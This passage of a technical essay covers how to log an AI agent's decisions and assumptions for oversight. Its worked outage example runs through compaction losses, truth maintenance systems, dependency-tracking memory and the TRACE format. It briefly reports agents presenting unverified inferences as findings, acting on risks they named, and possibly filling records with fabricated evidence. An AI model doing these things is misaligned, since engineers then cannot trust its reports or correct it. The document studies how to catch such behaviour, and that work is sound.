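The extra text is manageable. If the agents in OpenAI's example trace had written a 200-token entry with each of their 11 responses, they would have added 2,200 tokens to an output of 2,699, which would have noticeably slowed the run. Because each entry stays in the context, the entries would also have added as many as 11,000 tokens of input, an increase of about 4%. Sampling 100 reruns for every step would use far more tokens. Readers' time is also limited, and even the Atlas runs contained an average of 28 deferred and ruled-out options.

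Logging only consequential decisions reduces all of these drawbacks. *Beyond FAIR Data* recommends keeping lighter records of human decisions and recording the consequential ones at the level of a project or campaign. It notes that a fixed script can take thousands of measurements without any new high-level decision, while one decision can redirect a whole project. Atlas has a similar rule for interrupting an unattended run. The agent should raise a decision with the user if "a reasonable person could choose differently" and the choice has real consequences later.

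This rule works only if the agent recognises such a fork. The researcher whose agent used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000 might never have received an entry about it, because the agent may have treated the number as a minor detail. One incorrect if-statement invalidated another interviewee's entire experiment.

The harness should therefore apply its own rules, such as requiring an entry whenever the agent writes or changes a plan, takes an action that is hard to undo, or reports a verdict. Where the model's token probabilities are available, it can also require one when two actions are nearly tied. The listener decision would qualify because the agent made it when it wrote Plan 1. If the harness limits the list's length, as Bernstein does to keep a routing bug from filling the disk, it should record how many options it cut, or a reader may conclude that nobody considered them.

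Engineers can estimate how much these rules miss by reviewing a random sample of the unlogged steps. If they review 50 of 1,000 unlogged steps and find four consequential choices, the rules have probably missed about 80, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only four cases.

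## Recording the assumptions that were dropped

After the listener query, the outage agent read the system log of node 3 and never tested the network. A list of deferred options would show that the test was still pending, but not that the agent had proceeded as though the network were healthy or that its final diagnosis still depended on that assumption.

An assumption is a proposition that a choice depends on and that the agent has not established. A choice can depend on a proposition in two senses. In the first, the choice is sound only if the proposition is true, which an engineer can often work out from the record. In the second, the agent would have chosen differently if it had taken the proposition to be false, which the engineer can find out only by rerunning the decision. The choice to repair the listener depends on a healthy network in the first sense, because the repair won't reconnect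 anyone if the network path is broken. The log doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen differently if it had believed the path was broken.

An agent can also record an assumption as a finding, as the agent in the original run did when it inferred from a name lookup that all nodes were reachable.

### Four fates

The table shows what can happen to an assumption during a run, with invented variations on the outage as examples.

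| Fate | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent suspects a dead listener, and the status query finds one on node 3. |
| Refuted | The agent supposes that all three listeners are down, but nodes 1 and 2 return "OK". |
| Replaced without a test | The agent blames a firewall change, then sees the listener error and blames the listener instead. It never checks the firewall. |
| Forgotten | The agent writes "assume the network is fine for now" and never returns to it, but the plan still has no network test. |

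A final report usually has a place for assumptions that were confirmed or refuted. In Vispute and Kadam's format, a confirmed assumption can appear in the evidence chain and a refuted one among the rejected alternatives. But there is no test result to cite for an assumption that the agent replaced or forgot. If the agent first suspected the firewall and then switched to the listener, its report will present the evidence for the listener, and a reader will probably think the agent suspected the listener all along.

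The plans are a better place to look for dropped assumptions. Vispute and Kadam's format keeps versions of the plan, so an engineer can compare two of them, list the checks that disappeared, and look for a result that made each one unnecessary. If she finds no such result for a check, the agent probably replaced or forgot an assumption between the two versions. This works only for assumptions that led to a planned check.

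### Lost when the context shrinks

During a long run, an agent can also lose track of an assumption when the harness replaces an overlong context with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Suppose the outage agent's context contains "assume the network is fine for now; test it if the restart doesn't help", and this is replaced with "Listener on node 3 down. Next: read its system log." The summary keeps the plan but omits the assumption behind it and the condition for revisiting that assumption.

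Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related loss in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appeared once, in the first message, so they survived a compaction only if the summary repeated them. A language model checked each summary for the rules. The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

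The same study examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover what it is building from its own files, but a rule about how to work often exists only in the context. Assumptions usually exist only there too, though the study counted instructions, not assumptions.

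Information may be missing even when results are good. For the two models with the largest contexts that compacted regularly, task scores barely changed between frequent and rare compaction. One result suggests that lost reasoning can matter. When the harness deleted the models' earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. The other two models showed no such drop, and the test covered only three papers.

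*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports heavier losses of what it calls side constraints. On natural coding runs, no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. The paper proposes using a small model to read each user message and keep a separate list of constraints outside the context, which substantially improved retention. An operator could keep a list of assumptions in the same way, but the small model would also have to read the agent's reasoning.

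An engineer can test whether a summary changed what the agent did next. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) samples 24 next actions from each of four versions of the context: the full history, the previous summary followed by the new history, the updated summary, and the previous summary alone. If the outage agent returns to the network test when given either of the first two versions but not when given the updated summary, the latest compaction caused the change. The comparison can't show whether the summary omitted the assumption or included it in a form the model didn't use.

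### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Computer scientists worked out decades ago how a program can track what its conclusions depend on. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces the idea to Jon Doyle's MIT master's thesis, written in 1978 and published in 1979. Doyle divided the reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws conclusions, and a truth maintenance system, which records what each conclusion depends on and determines which ones to accept.

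de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a short sketch of how Doyle's system works. Every proposition has a node, which is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). Being out doesn't mean that the proposition is false, only that nothing currently supports it. A justification for a node has two lists. It is valid if every node on its inlist is in and every node on its outlist is out. An assumption is a node that the system believes because something else is out.

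The outage needs four nodes:

1. "There is a network fault" has no justification yet, so it is out.
2. "The network is healthy" has node 1 on its outlist. Since node 1 is out, node 2 is in, and it is an assumption.
3. "The listener on node 3 is down" is in because of the status query.
4. "The dead listener accounts for the whole outage" has nodes 2 and 3 on its inlist, so it is in.

Now a connection test fails. The problem solver adds a justification for node 1, so node 1 comes in. Node 2 loses its support and goes out, and node 4 goes out with it. Node 3 stays in because it never depended on the network. The system doesn't have to repeat the investigation or discard all of its results.

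The system can also drop an assumption in response to a contradiction. Suppose an administrator restarts the listener and the applications still can't connect. The system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it, picks one to drop, and adds a justification that removes it from the current beliefs. If several assumptions contributed, it may pick the wrong one.

### De Kleer's labels

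Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it can't easily compare two plausible diagnoses. De Kleer's version labels every conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. He calls each set an environment. If J is the collection of all justifications, then environment E belongs in the label of conclusion n only if

E, J ⊢ n

which means that n follows from E and J. The label leaves out any environment that leads to a contradiction, and any that contains a smaller environment already in the label. To find out whether a conclusion holds under a given set of assumptions, the system only has to check whether one of its environments is a subset of that set.

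The outage diagnosis rests on at least four assumptions:

- N: the network between the applications and the database is healthy.
- C: the failing applications connect through node 3.
- T: the status tool reports correctly.
- G: the system log of node 3 is accurate.

The agent never mentioned C, but it needs it, because two of the three listeners were running.

| Conclusion | Label | If the engineer withdraws N |
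|---|---|---|
| The listener on node 3 was down | {T}, {G} | Stands |
| A memory shortage killed it | {G} | Stands |
| The dead listener accounts for the whole outage | {T, C, N}, {G, C, N} | Falls |
| The memory shortage accounts for the whole outage | {G, C, N} | Falls |
| The agent can skip the network test | {N} | Falls |

The first conclusion has two environments because either the status tool or the system log is enough to support it. The fourth follows from the second and third together. Combining their environments gives {G, T, C, N} and {G, C, N}, and the system drops the larger one because the smaller one already supports the conclusion.

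A conclusion that falls when an assumption is dropped has lost its support but may still be true. The labels also show that the agent's verdict, "Out-of-memory kill on node 3", is ambiguous. It could mean only that the kill happened, which doesn't depend on N, or that the kill explains the ticket, which does. The logged confidence of 0.95 doesn't show which the agent meant.

If the restart doesn't help even though the status tool now reports a running listener, then T, C and N can't all be true. De Kleer calls such a set a nogood. The system removes {T, C, N} from the label of the third conclusion but keeps {G, C, N}, since the listener may still be dead if the tool misreported. Unlike Doyle's system, it doesn't have to choose which of the three assumptions to reject. De Kleer had met this problem in troubleshooting electronic circuits, where each assumption is that a particular component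 works, and the best next measurement is the one that gives the most information about the components not yet verified.

### Conclusions without dependencies

Both systems rely on the problem solver to supply every justification. A language model writes "the dead listener explains the failures" without listing what that conclusion depends on. If the harness prompts it for a list, that list may leave out C or include an assumption that played no part.

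The rest of the method carries over well. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each new output in a conversation still rests on what the conversation has established. Given the true dependencies, the program found every conclusion that a retraction affected, directly or indirectly, in under a microsecond per query. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to the memory of language model agents, but it takes the dependencies from human-readable annotations in its benchmark and leaves inferring them from raw text to future work. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgments about dependencies lead to missed or unnecessary revisions.

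When Doyle's system marks a node "out", that node can no longer support anything, but a sentence that an agent has withdrawn stays in its context and may still influence what it writes. An agent may also notice a problem without changing what it does. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents named a risk and often acted anyway.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) provides the best measurements of what dependency records can achieve. The study simulated long chat histories in which an agent verifies objects such as software packages, remembers the results, and later has to publish the objects. In one history, a software library that depends on a model signed with a certain key passes verification. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that somebody has revoked the key, and six sessions after that asks the agent to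 publish the library. The agent remembers that the library passed and wrongly publishes it, even though every entry in its memory was true when the agent wrote it.

With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure lay further up such a chain, and it still published 25% when that memory showed it everything at once. Tether, a system by Wang, Wu and colleagues, adds one field to each stored verdict, listing the exact versions it rested on. Before showing the agent a verdict, Tether checks these links across the whole memory and marks the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the affected objects and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than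 Tether.

These results depend on the text stating the dependency at the right moment. When the relation between two objects appeared in a different session from the verdict, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The links describe relations between objects, such as which key signed which model, and not the agent's reasoning. Such a system could warn an engineer that an old "network OK" entry depends on a firewall configuration that someone has since changed, but it couldn't show whether the agent had relied on that entry when it skipped the test.

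### TRACE

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposes combining dependency records with a rule about when an agent must write one. In its format, Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, each record covers one claim rather than a full run. The record gives the claim's type, such as predictive, causal or practical, because different types need different evidence. It also lists the evidence, the evidence still missing, and the warrant, which is the premise that connects the evidence to the claim.

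Recording the warrant helps catch hidden assumptions. To conclude from the name lookup that all nodes were reachable, the agent would have had to write that a machine is reachable if its name has an address, which an engineer reading it would reject at once.

Nobody can edit a stored record. Corrections are saved as new versions linked to the old ones, so a refuted assumption stays on file. The central rule is that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record that includes a verdict.

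Chang and Chang illustrate the format with a simulated flood. Four people are waiting for rescue, and a planner proposes sending a boat through the short North Channel. A prediction model puts the chance of success at 0.92, but its support score is only 0.28, and another score, 0.82, indicates that the situation is unlike those the model can handle. The first record therefore marks the claim that the channel is passable as deferred and lists the missing evidence, a current view of the route. A second record contains the approval for a drone flight to get that view. The drone finds debris, and a new version of the first record marks the claim as rejected but keeps the original forecast. Another record marks a longer southern route as supported, and the boat takes it once the human commander has given any required approval.

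The numbers are invented, and Chang and Chang report no closed-loop evaluation, meaning a test in which agents act on the records and then deal with the results. They plan to run one over several weeks with two identical agents, only one of which must write a record before storing a memory. They acknowledge that the rule checks whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true. An agent could satisfy it with fabricated evidence, so a TRACE record needs independent checks like any other record.

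The rule may also miss assumptions that an agent drops along the way. If the planner had lost interest in the North Channel before proposing anything, no lasting change would have depended on that claim, and the agent might never have written a record about it. For the outage, a log would need an entry whenever the agent starts to rely on an assumption and whenever its status changes:

| Time | Entry for "the network is healthy" |
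|---|---|
| 09:14:06 | Assumed. The agent puts off the network test. |
| 09:14:12 | Still untested. Plan 2 contains no network test. |
| 09:14:30 | Still untested. The verdict depends on it as an explanation of the ticket. |
| 10:05:00 | Refuted by a connection test. The explanation of the ticket loses its support. |

The third row is the most valuable, because an engineer can act on it before she closes the ticket.

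### Which assumptions to log

One objection is that no log can list every assumption. The listener query also assumes that the tool's software works, that node 3 is the machine the ticket refers to, and that the clocks are roughly right. People and models leave most of these assumptions unstated, and a log that tried to include them all would be useless.

A log doesn't need all of it. It needs the assumptions whose failure would change the choice, and an engineer can look for these by making one assumption false at a time and rerunning the decision:

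sensitivity(A) = | p(choice in the original context) − p(choice in a context where A is false) |

Suppose she wants to know why the agent read the log of node 3 straight after the listener query. The figures are invented.

| What she changes | Assumption that becomes false | Reruns that read the log next | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 90 of 100 | |
| The ticket says the applications connect through node 1 | C | 25 of 100 | 0.65 |
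| An alert reports lost network traffic | N | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| The status tool notes that its data is an hour old | T | 55 of 100 | 0.35 |
| The clock on node 3 is five minutes slow | The clocks agree | 89 of 100 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.20, she would log the first three assumptions and leave out the one about the clocks. Each decision needs its own list, because another choice, such as matching log entries to the time of the failure, might depend on the clocks. She can also multiply each sensitivity by the chance that the assumption is false. If that chance is 10% for N and 2% for C, the products are 0.05 and 0.013, so N deserves attention first even though the agent is more sensitive to C.

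Reruns show what would change the agent's choice, which may differ from what should change it. If the ticket says that the applications use node 1 and the agent still goes straight to node 3's log in 88 of 100 reruns, C has almost no effect on the choice. The diagnosis still depends on C, so she should log it and report as a fault that it barely affects the agent's choice.

She can test only the assumptions she has thought of, but she can find others in the agent's own text. The system in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) extracts implicit assumptions from a model's reasoning and plans around them. In two sets of simulated household tasks, it did better than methods based on frequent communication. *Solver Agent* (2026), a program for calculations in theoretical physics, requires the model to write down its reading of the problem before deriving anything, and to cite the assumptions it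 uses in later steps. A limitation noted in the paper is that nobody can scrutinise an assumption until someone has written it down. Reports on past incidents can supply assumptions that the agent never mentions.

Changing one assumption at a time misses those that can substitute for each other, just as deleting one of two overlapping reasons can hide the effect of both. The conclusion that the listener was down has the label {T}, {G}, so if she casts doubt on the status tool, the agent can still rely on the system log, and vice versa.

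Testing every pair takes a lot of work, since twenty assumptions form 190 pairs. De Kleer's labels can shorten the list, because a conclusion loses its support only when every environment in its label has lost at least one assumption. If the label is {T}, {G}, she has to make both T and G false. If it is {T, C, N}, {G, C, N}, withdrawing N alone, C alone, or T and G together is enough.

Since the labels may be incomplete, she should also test pairs in which a single fault could make both sources wrong. The status tool and the copy of the system log may both come from the same monitoring software on node 3. If that software freezes, both will be out of date but will seem to confirm each other.
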